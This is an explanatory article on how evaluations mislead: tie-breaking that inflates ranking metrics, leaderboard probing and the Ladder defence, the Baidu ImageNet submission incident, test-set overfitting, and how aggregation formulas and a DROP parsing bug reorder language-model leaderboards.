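Random placement gives slightly different results on each run, but the average is easy to work out when there is only one right answer. Suppose *a* candidates score higher than the right answer, and *t* candidates, including the right answer, share its score. If every order of the tied candidates is equally likely, the right answer is equally likely to take each rank from *a* + 1 to *a* + *t*.

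The number of those ranks that fall within the top K is K − a, but it cannot be below 0 or above t. Dividing by t gives the chance of a hit:

expected Hits@K = max(0, min(t, K − a)) / t

For NDCG@K, each rank within the top K contributes its usual value, and each has a probability of 1/t:

expected NDCG@K = (1/t) × the sum of 1/log₂(r + 1) for r from a + 1 to min(a + t, K)

If nothing else shares the right answer's score, then t = 1 and both formulas give the ordinary result.

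Suppose a model gives one right answer and 30 wrong ones the same score, so that a = 0 and t = 31. If the right answer is stored first, Hits@10 and NDCG@10 are both 1. Under random tie-breaking, which here amounts to pure guessing, ten of the 31 possible ranks are in the top ten, so expected Hits@10 is 10/31, or about 0.323. The NDCG values at those ten ranks add up to 4.544, so expected NDCG@10 is 4.544/31, or about 0.147.

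A smaller block of tied candidates can also affect Hits@10 if it spans the top-ten cutoff. If eight candidates score higher than the right answer and four others tie with it, the right answer could rank anywhere from ninth to thirteenth. Hits@10 is 1 if the evaluation puts the right answer first among the tied candidates, but averages 2/5 if it breaks the tie at random.

Applying the measure to the average rank gives a different answer. In the block of 31 the average rank is 16, so Hits@10 would be 0 instead of 0.323, and the reciprocal rank would be 1/16, or 0.063, instead of an expected 0.130. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) recommends the average rank and suggests that it should match random tie-breaking on large tests. That is true of the mean rank, but need not be true of these three measures when tied blocks are large.

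### Why neural networks give identical scores

The exact ties in CapsE and ConvKB are surprising because neural networks compute scores to many decimal places. The ties came from a standard component called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Sun and colleagues found that 92.2% of the units in CapsE and 87.3% of those in ConvKB output 0 for the right answers in the test, compared with 41.1% in ConvE. With so few units active, many candidates received the same score.

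Rossi and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining CapsE with a "leaky" version of the unit, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. On FB15k-237, the original CapsE had a Hits@1 of 49.2% when the right answer was ranked first among tied answers and 7.3% when it was given their average rank. With leaky units, the two figures were 12.5% and 12.2%. The change nearly eliminated the ties and also made the model better at the task.

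Leaky ReLU worked less well on a third dataset, YAGO3-10. The original CapsE scored 100% when the right answer was ranked first among ties and 0% when tied answers received their average rank, much as a model that gave every answer the same score would. The leaky version still scored 26.8% and 0%, so ReLU was not the only cause of the ties.

Rounding inside the computer can also create ties. Another model, CrossE, applies a sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), as its final step, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic a larger x always gives a larger σ(x), so the candidates keep their order. But a 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits, and σ(18) and σ(20) both come out as exactly 1. Rossi and colleagues removed the sigmoid from CrossE's evaluation without changing the trained model. On YAGO3-10, Hits@1 had been 38.7% when the right answer was placed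 first among tied candidates and 33.1% when tied candidates stayed in stored order. Without the sigmoid, it was 33.4% under both rules.

### The same fault in group recommendation

Six years later, a sigmoid caused the same problem in research on group recommendation, which tries to predict what a group will choose, such as which film friends will watch together. *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (Ma and Cheng, 2026) retrained five recent methods and scored each set of predictions twice, once with the released test code and once with the expected-score formulas. Four of the methods rank one item the group chose against 100 randomly sampled others. The fifth, DHMAE, ranks it against all the items, so its scores can be compared only with each other.

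The methods learn from pairs of items, one that the group chose and one that it did not, with raw scores s₊ and s₋. The usual training loss is

−log σ(s₊ − s₋),

which falls as the chosen item's lead grows. The affected code also applied a sigmoid to each score first:

−log σ(σ(s₊) − σ(s₋)).

Raw scores of 18 and 20 are different, but after the extra sigmoid, the code's 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to 1. The test code listed the chosen item first and sorted with the default routine of NumPy, a standard numerical library. That routine does not guarantee that tied items keep their original order, but here it tended to leave the chosen item ahead of the items it tied with.

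The results below are for Hits@1 on groups in CAMRa2011, one of the two datasets. The last column gives the average number of items tied for the top score in the original version.

| Method | Released test code | Expected under random tie-breaking | Expected after removing the extra sigmoid | Items tied for top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHMAE | 0.9782 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 5,524 |
| DGGVAE | 0.9320 | 0.0611 | 0.2269 | 18.2 |
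| AlignGroup | 0.7400 | 0.1094 | 0.2153 | 8.6 |
| ITR | 0.6057 | 0.1420 | 0.2128 | 5.3 |
| ConsRec | 0.2228 | 0.2209 | 0.2209 | 1.0 |

DHMAE gave about three-quarters of all items the same top score. Choosing at random among 5,524 items would succeed about 0.02% of the time, so DHMAE's hit rate of almost 98% contained practically no information about what groups liked. ConsRec, the oldest method, scored far worse than the others under the released code because it alone had almost no ties. Under random tie-breaking, it scored highest of the four comparable methods.

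Without the extra sigmoid, those four were within 0.015 of one another. CubeRec, an older method that the recent papers had used for comparison, scored 0.2248, almost the same as the best of them. CubeRec led the comparable methods on eight of the ten group results, which covered five measures on each of two datasets. The newer methods did somewhat better at recommending items to individual users, and AlignGroup had the best corrected Hits@1 for that task on Mafengwo, the other dataset. Some of the reported progress may therefore be real, but the consistent lead over older methods disappeared. Ma and Cheng did not retune every method after the correction, so the final order of such close scores is uncertain.

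Removing the extra sigmoid from ConsRec lowered its expected Hits@1 for groups on Mafengwo from 0.6152 to 0.4901, probably because squeezing the scores had made training steadier. Ma and Cheng made up for this by dividing the score difference by 64 inside the usual loss, which raised expected Hits@1 to 0.6221 with almost no ties.

### Shuffling the candidates

Anyone with the saved scores can check for this fault without retraining a model. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation row-order invariant if rearranging the candidates, with their scores and labels unchanged, always gives the same final ranking. The paper's permutation test shuffles each list of candidates, ranks it again and compares the results. A stable sort by score alone fails the test if the shuffle swaps two tied candidates.

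They applied the idea to 30,000 test cases from Amazon's beauty products, each with one item the customer had reviewed and 30 sampled alternatives. A simple score measured how well each product matched the customer's history on three yes-or-no attributes: fragrance-free, cruelty-free and sulfate-free. Three such attributes allow only eight combinations, so the 31 products can have at most eight different scores, and some must tie.

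NDCG@10 was 0.85 when the real item was stored first. When Guo and colleagues broke ties without using the stored order, NDCG@10 fell to 0.17 and Hits@10 fell from 0.9997 to 0.3526. Giving all 31 products the same score would produce an NDCG@10 of 0.147 and a Hits@10 of 0.323, so the attributes helped only a little.

The fault also changed which score looked best. In a similar test on MovieLens film ratings, matching films by six attributes had an NDCG@10 of 0.838 when the real item was ranked first among ties, compared with 0.591 for recommending popular films. With neutral tie-breaking, attribute matching fell to 0.233 and popularity stayed at 0.591. Guo and colleagues chose scores that would show the mechanism clearly, so their results do not indicate how many published recommender tests have the problem.

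Shuffling the whole list before a stable sort removes the right answer's advantage on average. Moving only the right answer to a random position, which is how Sun and colleagues describe their random protocol, may not remove it. For example, if the only wrong answer that ties with it is stored at the end of a list of 31, the right answer wins the tie from 30 of its 31 possible positions. The difference is probably small in a graph of thousands of entities, provided that their stored order is unrelated to their scores.

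### Random, averaged and hash-based tie-breaking

Guo and colleagues used the Amazon data to compare three kinds of tie-breaking rule that avoid the stored order. The first breaks ties at random many times and reports the mean and spread of the scores. The second uses the formulas for the expected score. The third sorts tied items by a hash, a scrambled but repeatable number computed from a published seed, the user's ID and the item's ID.

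The expected NDCG@10 was 0.1693, a single hash gave 0.1702, and 100 hashes with different seeds averaged 0.1694 with a standard deviation of 0.0012. Switching among these rules therefore changed the score far less than switching from any of them to the stored order.

The expected score is usually the best choice for comparing models, because it needs no seed and contains no luck from the ties. But it doesn't produce a list, so an engineer who needs the same ranking every time a program runs can't use it. A hash gives the same ranking each time, but the score still depends partly on the seed. With a standard deviation of 0.0012 across seeds, two models whose scores differ in the third decimal could swap places, and a developer free to choose the seed could try a hundred and publish the best result. Setting the seed before anyone sees the scores prevents developers from choosing it this way.

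Rounding can also create ties between the hashes used to break ties. The first version of the Amazon code converted its 64-bit hashes to 32-bit numbers, and in one of the 30,000 cases two different items ended up with the same value. This swapped two tied items but didn't affect the results.

Some tie-breaking rules deserve credit as part of the product. According to Lin and Yang, organizers of a TREC task on searching tweets found that listing tied tweets from newest to oldest improved the results. A real search engine has the time each tweet was posted, so it can use the same rule for its users. It cannot reproduce gains that come from keeping tied items in the order of a test list with the right answer at the front, because it has no such list.

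Guo and colleagues ask researchers to report six things:

- how they chose the candidates, including any random seeds;
- where the right answer stood before sorting;
- how often ties occurred, how often they included the right answer and how often they crossed the top-K threshold;
- the tie-breaking rule;
- the result of a permutation test;
- the score under a second tie-breaking rule or the expected score, whenever ties could affect the result.

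The third item would have exposed DHMAE immediately, since every group in CAMRa2011 had a tie for the top score.

None of these studies shows that anyone created ties or chose a tie-breaking rule to inflate a score. Putting the right answer first is a convenient way to store test data, and the extra sigmoid sometimes helped training. Much of the affected recommender code was also derived from, or closely related to, ConsRec's, so later teams may have inherited the test without examining how it sorted.

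## Competition leaderboards and rounded feedback, from 2015

Entrants in a machine-learning competition see their scores while they can still change their entries, so they can use the scores themselves to climb the leaderboard. On Kaggle, a popular contest site, the organizer publishes the test questions and hides the correct labels. Teams upload lists of predictions, and the site marks each list on two random parts of the test. A public leaderboard shows the scores on one part throughout the contest, while the scores on the other part stay hidden until the end, when they decide the final ranking.

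### How precise scores leak hidden labels

Suppose the public part has 4,000 labels, each either 0 or 1. A team submits a list of predictions, changes one and submits again. The score moves by 1/4,000, or 0.00025, and the direction of the move shows the correct label. In 2015 Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is precise enough to show the change. Getting the whole answer key this way would take about 4,000 submissions.

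A team can raise its score with far fewer. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that uses only random guesses:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept lists give.
4. Submit the combined list.

On 4,000 labels, the kept lists score about 50.6% on average, so each of their answers is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A majority vote over many lists increases that advantage. The gain over 50% is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public labels, so four times as many submissions give about twice the gain. By a rough calculation, the combined list scores 53.6% after 100 submissions and 57.1% after 400. The best single list out of 400 would typically score only about 52.3%.

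Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a test with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them public. The combined list did no better than chance on the other 8,000, so the attacker had learned nothing about the task. The attacker didn't need to know which labels were public.

Ordinary rounding gives little protection. The attack still works if the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels, so it would work even on a leaderboard that rounds scores to whole percentages.

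### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it is clearly better than the team's previous best. They state the rule for error rates, but it works the same way for accuracy:

1. Before the contest, choose a margin η, such as one percentage point.
2. Mark each new entry on the hidden public labels.
3. If its accuracy beats the team's last reported score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it.
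4. Otherwise, report the old score again.

The first entry always receives a score. With a margin of one point, five submissions might go as follows.

| Submission | Measured accuracy | Must exceed | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.32% | – | 74% |
| 2 | 74.90% | 75% | 74% |
| 3 | 75.60% | 75% | 76% |
| 4 | 75.10% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 | 77.20% | 77% | 77% |

The team cannot tell that its second entry was better than its first, or that its fourth was worse than its third. An attacker who changes one label at a time would usually see no change in the score. But rounding may also hide a real improvement of half a point, and teams with slightly different models will often tie, so the organizer still needs a tie-breaking rule.

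Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the reported best score and the true performance of the best entry so far. With a suitable margin, after k submissions this error is very likely to be at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The proof counts the different sequences of feedback a team could receive, because each new entry can depend on the hidden labels only through earlier feedback. The reported score can rise only about 1/η times, where η is the margin, so a list of when it rose and to what value describes the whole sequence. For 1,000 submissions and a one-point margin, that list takes at most about 1,900 bits. Exact scores on 4,000 labels could convey up to about 12,000 bits over the same number of submissions.

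Because few sequences are possible, there are few entries that the team could be led to submit. For any one of them, the chance of a badly misleading score falls exponentially as the number of test labels grows. With enough labels, probably none of the possible entries has such a score. A wider margin reduces the number of sequences but makes the reports coarser, and the cube root comes from balancing these two effects.

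The bound's main advantage is that it grows slowly with the number of submissions. On 4,000 labels, going from 100 to 400 submissions raises it by about 3%, while the gain from the random-guess attack on an ordinary leaderboard doubles. But the bound is a weak guarantee for a test of that size. Ignoring the constant, it allows an error of about 16 percentage points after 1,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n), which leaves a gap between the best known guarantee and this limit.

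### A margin that adjusts itself

A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version without one. It compares the new entry with the team's previous best on every question and calculates s, the standard deviation of the differences. If the new entry wins by more than s/√n, the leaderboard reports its score to the nearest 1/n.

If two entries disagree on 400 of the 4,000 questions, the new one must get about 20 more of them right than wrong. If they disagree on only 100, it needs a lead of about ten. The required lead is roughly the square root of the number of disagreements, so a team refining a good model can pass with smaller improvements. An equally good entry would pass by luck about 15% of the time. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic, because the usual statistics do not account for repeated entries that depend on earlier results.

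This version of the Ladder nevertheless held up in simulation, where random guessing produced only a small bias. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by chance, so records soon become rare. The paper also tests this version on 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle photo-rating contest. A few teams in the top ten swapped places, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Since that contest had little overfitting, this result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, while the evidence that it stops an attack comes from the simulation.

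One weakness is that a team can open several accounts and get separate feedback on each. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, apart from logarithmic factors.

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a leaderboard with a similar margin, where AI agents compete to improve solutions to open problems. To take first place, a solution must beat the current best by a minimum amount set for each problem. The margin is meant to stop trivial changes and small numerical differences between computers from changing the leader, and the organizers try to keep it low enough to reward gradual progress. Unlike the Ladder's margin, it is measured against a rival's score, so it favours whoever reached the top first.

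### Baidu's 200 submissions to ImageNet

Three months after Blum and Hardt's paper appeared, the organizers of the ImageNet challenge, then the leading test of image recognition, discovered a team using many accounts. Their test server allowed two submissions a week. According to ImageNet's June 2 statement (2015), the team, from the Chinese company Baidu, had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 submissions over five days in March.

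Baidu had announced an error rate of 4.58%. The nearest rival's was 4.8%, according to the BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test*, a gap of 0.22 percentage points.

The organizers saw two possible advantages in the extra submissions. Baidu's team could pick the luckiest of many nearly identical models, and it could use test results to decide which research ideas to pursue. The organizers called the first advantage "small but potentially significant" and did not estimate its size, so it is unclear whether Baidu would have led without the extra submissions. Developers who privately test many variants in an arena and publish only the best can benefit from the same kind of selection.

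ImageNet's organizers said the results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu's team not to enter the challenge or use the server for 12 months. The team apologized for what it called a mistake. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Baidu later dismissed the team's leader after finding that he had told junior engineers to exceed the limit.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

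Adaptive overfitting is a gain in test score that comes from reusing the test, without a matching gain on new data. Researchers once thought it was common in competitions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites Kaggle as clear evidence, because comparing public scores with final scores "frequently reveals significant overfitting".

A larger study found much less overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Among the highest-scoring entries, any overfitting was typically worth less than one percentage point of accuracy. The paper looks most closely at 34 contests scored by accuracy, five of which had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One of the five had split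 its test set unevenly, three had very small test sets, and one had recordings from only seven people. The paper suggests using at least 10,000 test examples.

Roelofs and colleagues questioned whether limits on test reuse make results more reliable. Their data can't resolve this question, because Kaggle limited submissions during these contests. They also deliberately studied scores, not changes in rank. A half-point effect hardly matters to someone judging whether a model works, but it is more than twice the margin by which Baidu led ImageNet.

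Several things could explain why ordinary teams overfit so little. Models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, so trying another one reveals little new about the labels. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit than yes-or-no tests. Blum and Hardt suggest that a researcher who reacts only to clear improvements is in effect following the Ladder voluntarily.

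Later work on hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that researchers choose before training, also found modest effects. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that about 60% of searches showed no overtuning, which occurs when a search abandons a setting for one that is worse on new data. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing settings directly on the test. For each set of 30 candidates, they compared the one that did best on separate validation data with the one that did best on the test.

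On CIFAR-10, an image test, both methods led to the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same settings. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, this happened in only 13%. In 20 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, the average gain from choosing on the test was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when everyone tuned on the test, but that result doesn't cover a case like Baidu's, where one team had far more access to the test than the others. A team that tunes on the test has an advantage over one that doesn't, and on two of the datasets, trying about three settings was enough to make the gain statistically detectable.

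### What competition rules reward

Kaggle breaks exact ties in favor of the team that submitted earlier, according to a guide for entrants by Aralia, an education company. ARC Prize, which runs contests on visual puzzles and games, used the same principle for its 2025 paper awards. An older contest on another site, AIcrowd, combined it with rounding scores to three decimals. In a forum thread, *Question about ranking*, the organizers said they saw no value in smaller differences, while a competitor objected that the better model should win the tie. The AIcrowd rule gives teams a reason to submit early and removes the reward for improving the fourth decimal, but it can rank a slightly worse model ahead of a better one.

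IOAI (2026), which runs a school olympiad in artificial intelligence, chose a more useful tie-breaker for its contest between AI models. It asks entrants to report running time, cost and tokens used, partly to help rank models that tie on quality. This rewards efficiency, which matters to users, although the figures are self-reported.

**Submission limits.** *The 1st AI Children Challenge* (2026) allowed ten submissions a day on Kaggle. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced that a 2026 contest would cut its daily limit from 50 to ten. Such limits slow attacks on a leaderboard but don't prevent them. Ten submissions a day for 90 days makes 900, enough for someone who guesses at random and uses the scores as feedback to reach about 61% accuracy on a public leaderboard with 4,000 yes-or-no labels.

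Submission limits that apply to each entry also favor organizations that enter several models. IOAI allowed 50 submissions per problem for each model and at most three models per organization, so one organization could make 150 submissions per problem. It charged €25,000 for each model beyond the free allowance, which a large company could still afford.

**Final scoring.** Scoring final entries on a fresh test removes most of the benefit of probing the public one. In 2025, ARC Prize used one hidden set of puzzles for its live leaderboard and scored final entries once on another. Teams had to publish their code before learning their final scores, and ARC Prize kept this rule for 2026. The AI Children Challenge planned to rerun teams' code on the original data and on two new splits of it, which favours methods that work beyond a single test set.

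The protection is weaker if the organizer scores all of a team's entries on the private labels and counts only the best. A team unsure whether its predictions are too high or too low can then submit both a raised and a lowered version, and the one that scores better will count.

**Prize thresholds.** ARC Prize reserved its 2025 grand prize for scores of at least 85%. The best of 1,455 teams reached 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so the threshold had no effect on the ranking. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%, which rewards reaching that score early as well as ability.

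The rank needed for a Kaggle gold medal depends on how many teams enter. According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), gold goes to the top 10% of teams when fewer than 100 enter, the top ten when 100 to 249 enter, and the top ten plus 0.2% of all teams when 250 or more enter. In a large contest, 500 additional teams therefore create one more gold place, even if all of them do badly.

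When only the top scores win prizes, teams have a reason to choose an erratic method over a better one. *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026) reports this in a Kaggle mathematics contest with 50 problems, where the best-scoring public program had highly variable results and the final ranking changed a lot.

Suppose a steady method averages 42 right answers with a standard deviation of 1, and an erratic one averages 41 with a standard deviation of 2. If scores follow a normal curve, the steady method reaches 45 about once in 740 attempts and the erratic one about once in 44. If 200 teams used the erratic method, on average four or five would reach 45 and probably finish ahead of a team using the steady one. Nakago proposes showing all the problems at once, so that teams can plan their computing time, and perhaps accepting several answers with a confidence level for each. He warns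 that the second change would make it easier to probe the leaderboard for hidden answers.

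## Combining many tests into one rank, from 2018

A Kaggle contest ranks entries on a single task, but most leaderboards for language models combine several. GLUE, a benchmark from 2018, averaged results from nine language tasks, and some later benchmarks have combined hundreds. The formula chosen to combine these results into one aggregate score can change a model's rank.

### Four formulas, four orders

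Most benchmarks use one of these formulas:

- The plain average adds up a model's scores and divides by the number of tests.
- The rescaled average first converts each score so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. If guessing would score c, a score of s becomes 100 × (s − c) / (100 − c).
- The mean win rate is the share of comparisons with other entrants, across all the tests, that the model wins.
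- The Borda count treats each test as a ballot.

If every model has taken every test and no scores tie, the win rate is the Borda count divided by a constant, so both rank the models in the same order. The rankings can differ when scores tie, because some versions of the Borda count give half a point for a tie, while a common win-rate formula counts only outright wins.

Suppose Aster, Birch and Cedar take a test with two answer options per question, where guessing scores 50, and two open-ended tests, where guessing scores 0.

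| Model | Two-option test | First open test | Second open test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 70 | 80 | 40 |
| Birch | 90 | 50 | 41 |
| Cedar | 70 | 52 | 42 |

Each formula puts them in a different order.

| Formula | Aster | Birch | Cedar | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 63.3 | 60.3 | 54.7 | Aster, Birch, Cedar |
| Rescaled average | 53.3 | 57.0 | 44.7 | Birch, Aster, Cedar |
| Mean win rate, nothing for a tie | 33% | 50% | 50% | Birch and Cedar tied, then Aster |
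| Borda count, half a point for a tie | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | Cedar, Birch, Aster |

Aster has the best plain average because of its 28-point lead on the first open test. Rescaling doubles Birch's lead on the two-option test from 20 points to 40. Cedar has the lowest average under both formulas, but it beats Birch by one or two points on each open test. Those narrow wins count as much as Aster's 28-point win. Cedar also gets half a point for tying with Aster, which puts it ahead of Birch.

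On real leaderboards, the best models are often the same under different formulas. In *VOTE’N’RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues re-ranked 30 systems on GLUE, and the top three were the same under the average and the Borda count. The rank of the human baseline (people's score on the same tasks) depended much more on the formula. It was 15th by average but second under plurality, which counts only first places, because people still had the best score on several tasks.

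### Rescaling and the floor at zero

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, switched to averaging rescaled scores in 2024. Hugging Face, the company that ran it, acknowledges in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that this amounts to changing the weight of each test. A one-point gap in raw scores becomes 2 points on a test with two answer options, 1.33 with four and 1.11 with ten.

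The announcement illustrates the change with two weak models. Model A scores 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 for A and 25 for B, and the announcement gives the rescaled averages as almost 0 for A and 5 for B. The formula changes A's 52 to 4, for an average of 2, and B's 40 to −20, for an average of −5, which would leave A ahead. B reaches 5 and takes the lead only if the code replaces negative scores with 0.

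That floor is a threshold, and it slightly favours guessing. A model that guesses on 198 four-option questions will score above or below chance by luck. If scores below chance count as 0 and scores above it are kept, the model's expected score is about 1.6 instead of 0.

Rescaled scores are also easy to confuse with raw ones. In a forum post, *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user got 18.61 for Llama-2-7B on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, but the leaderboard showed 9.57. Both figures fit the same result, since (18.61 − 10) / 0.9 is 9.57. Two equal models could therefore appear nine points apart if one score was raw and the other rescaled.

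### Win rates depend on who else enters

A model's average stays the same whoever else enters, but its win rate may not. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tests and three models:

- On four tests the order is A, B, C.
- On three tests it is B, C, A.
- On two tests it is C, A, B.

A and B each win 10 comparisons and C wins 7. Then a fourth model enters and finishes directly below B on every test, which makes it a clone of B. B beats it nine times and A beats it six times, so B now leads A by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives A 17, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

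A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 rules out a complete cure for methods that use only the order of models on each test. With at least three models and no restriction on the results, no such method can meet all of these conditions:

- No single test decides the whole ranking.
- A model that beats another on every test ranks above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each test.

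The win rate fails the last condition. To measure how badly, Zhang and Hardt studied eleven leaderboards that ranked by win rate. Three came from HELM, a large set of language-model tests run at Stanford University, and seven from HEIM, its counterpart for image generators. They ranked the top 20% of models on each board against one another, then searched the other 80% for the models that would change that order most if added. On more than half of the boards, at least one leading model moved by at least half the maximum distance, which would be five places in a group of 11 leaders.

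These are worst cases, because the search picked the most disruptive additions. Rofin and colleagues added systems at random instead. They started with two GLUE systems, added the other 28 one by one, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the first two. This happened about eight times on average with the Borda count, three times with Copeland's rule and never with the plain average. But Copeland's rule left more systems tied than Borda did.

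Near-copies appear even when nobody is trying to exploit the formula, because developers often release a model in several sizes. The largest tends to beat the smaller ones on almost every test.

### Diversity against stability

Adding models to a leaderboard that ranks by average score doesn't change the relative order of the models already on it, so Zhang and Hardt used a different method for seven such leaderboards. They simulated replacing part of a test's answer key with random labels. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test without changing their expected order, which has the same effect as giving the test less weight. They then searched for the share of labels to randomize in each test that would change the overall ranking most.

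They compared the result with each benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if every test ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings look random.

| Leaderboard | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |

The correlation between diversity and the share of swapped pairs was 0.96 for leaderboards that used averages and 0.61 for those that used win rates. Zhang and Hardt conclude that a benchmark becomes less stable as it becomes more varied.

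Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. If one model beats another on every test, no choice of weights can reverse their order, so a benchmark whose tests all agree is bound to be stable. The noise could also cover up to 99% of a test's questions, or slightly more, which nearly deletes the test, and many people would not call that an irrelevant change. The result is better read as a warning that the choice of weights, including the choice to weight every test equally, largely determines the ranking on a varied benchmark.

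### HELM's move from win rates to averages

Stanford CRFM's newer HELM leaderboards rank models by mean score, including *HELM Arabic* (2025) and HELM Long Context, a leaderboard for very long documents published three months earlier. This removes the weakness that Zhang and Hardt measured, because adding a model can no longer reorder the models already on the leaderboard.

When a benchmark averages raw scores, tests with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking, even if all tests nominally count the same. HELM Long Context averages five tests. On one, which compares a summary's wording with a reference, the 11 models scored between 0.110 and 0.176, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores changes the average by only 0.013. On a question-answering test, they scored between 0.35 and 0.70, a gap that changes the average by 0.07.

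The Borda count gives all five tests equal influence. It changes the order behind the leader when applied to the scores that Stanford CRFM published for all 11 models, with a tie counting as half a point.

| Model | Average | Rank by average | Borda count | Rank by Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 46 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 32.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 35 | 3 |
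| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 33.5 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 36 | 2 |

Different models take second and fifth place. With the same scores, the order of two models can also depend on which others are included. Palmyra ranks above GPT-4.1 mini when all 11 models are counted, but would have lost to it by 4.5 points to 5 if only those two and Gemini had been included.

HELM is unlikely to revisit the question. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since June 1, 2026, and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards.

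### What one question is worth

If a leaderboard gives k tests equal weight and one of them has n questions, a single answer on that test moves the average by 100/(nk) points. With five tests, one answer on a 198-question test moves that test's score by about 0.5 points and the average by about 0.1, which is enough to change an average printed to one decimal. One answer on a 30-question mathematics contest moves the contest score by 3.3 points and the average by 0.67, nearly seven times as much.

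Each of the five tests in HELM Long Context had 100 questions, so one more right answer on a test marked right or wrong adds 0.002 to the average. GPT-4.1 mini's lead over Gemini, calculated from the printed test scores, is about 0.0022, or roughly one question. The rounded averages, 0.530 and 0.527, make the lead look like 0.003.

Rounding causes larger errors if it comes before the averaging. If a leaderboard first rounded every test score to a whole percentage, the average could be wrong by up to half a point. That is as much as five questions on the 198-question test, and it could reverse the order of two models.

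One remedy is to pool all the questions and count each one equally, but then the longest test dominates. In *Average Column*, a user named DaytonaPhil called the Open LLM Leaderboard's average statistically invalid and asked for its removal. The maintainers replied that they wanted to average across capabilities and treat each task as one block, whatever its size. That is reasonable if the tests measure different skills, but a few answers on a short test can then outweigh many on a long one.

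Repeated attempts make the steps between possible scores smaller. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 attempts per question, which makes one answer on a 30-question contest worth 0.04 points instead of 3.3.

### DROP and the full stop

A fault in one test can also change an average. In late 2023 the Open LLM Leaderboard added three tests to its original four. One was DROP, which asks models to read a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate. Its F1 score measures how closely the words in an answer match a reference answer. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the other tests.

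Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post about the investigation, traces the low scores to two rules in the test code.

The code converted numbers to a standard form, so a reference answer of "10" became "10.0". But it didn't convert a number in the model's output if a line break followed it. If a model correctly answered "10" and then started a new line, its answer didn't match the reference.

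The code ended each output at the first full stop, so an answer of 12.25 was cut to 12, and no model got any decimal answer right. Many of the better models also imitated the layout of the examples in the prompt. After giving the answer, they started a new line and wrote another passage, which continued until its first full stop. The extra words lowered the F1 score.

A user in the discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) had also noticed the problem, pointing out that Mistral 7B answered the first question correctly with "10" and then continued with a new passage.

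Each of the seven tests counted for a seventh of the average, so a model that should have scored 50 on DROP but scored 8 lost six points overall. The ranking changed because some models lost more than others. Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B scored far below expectations on DROP, while Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B scored about as well as their other results suggested. Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B therefore gained on the other two because of how the code read the answers.

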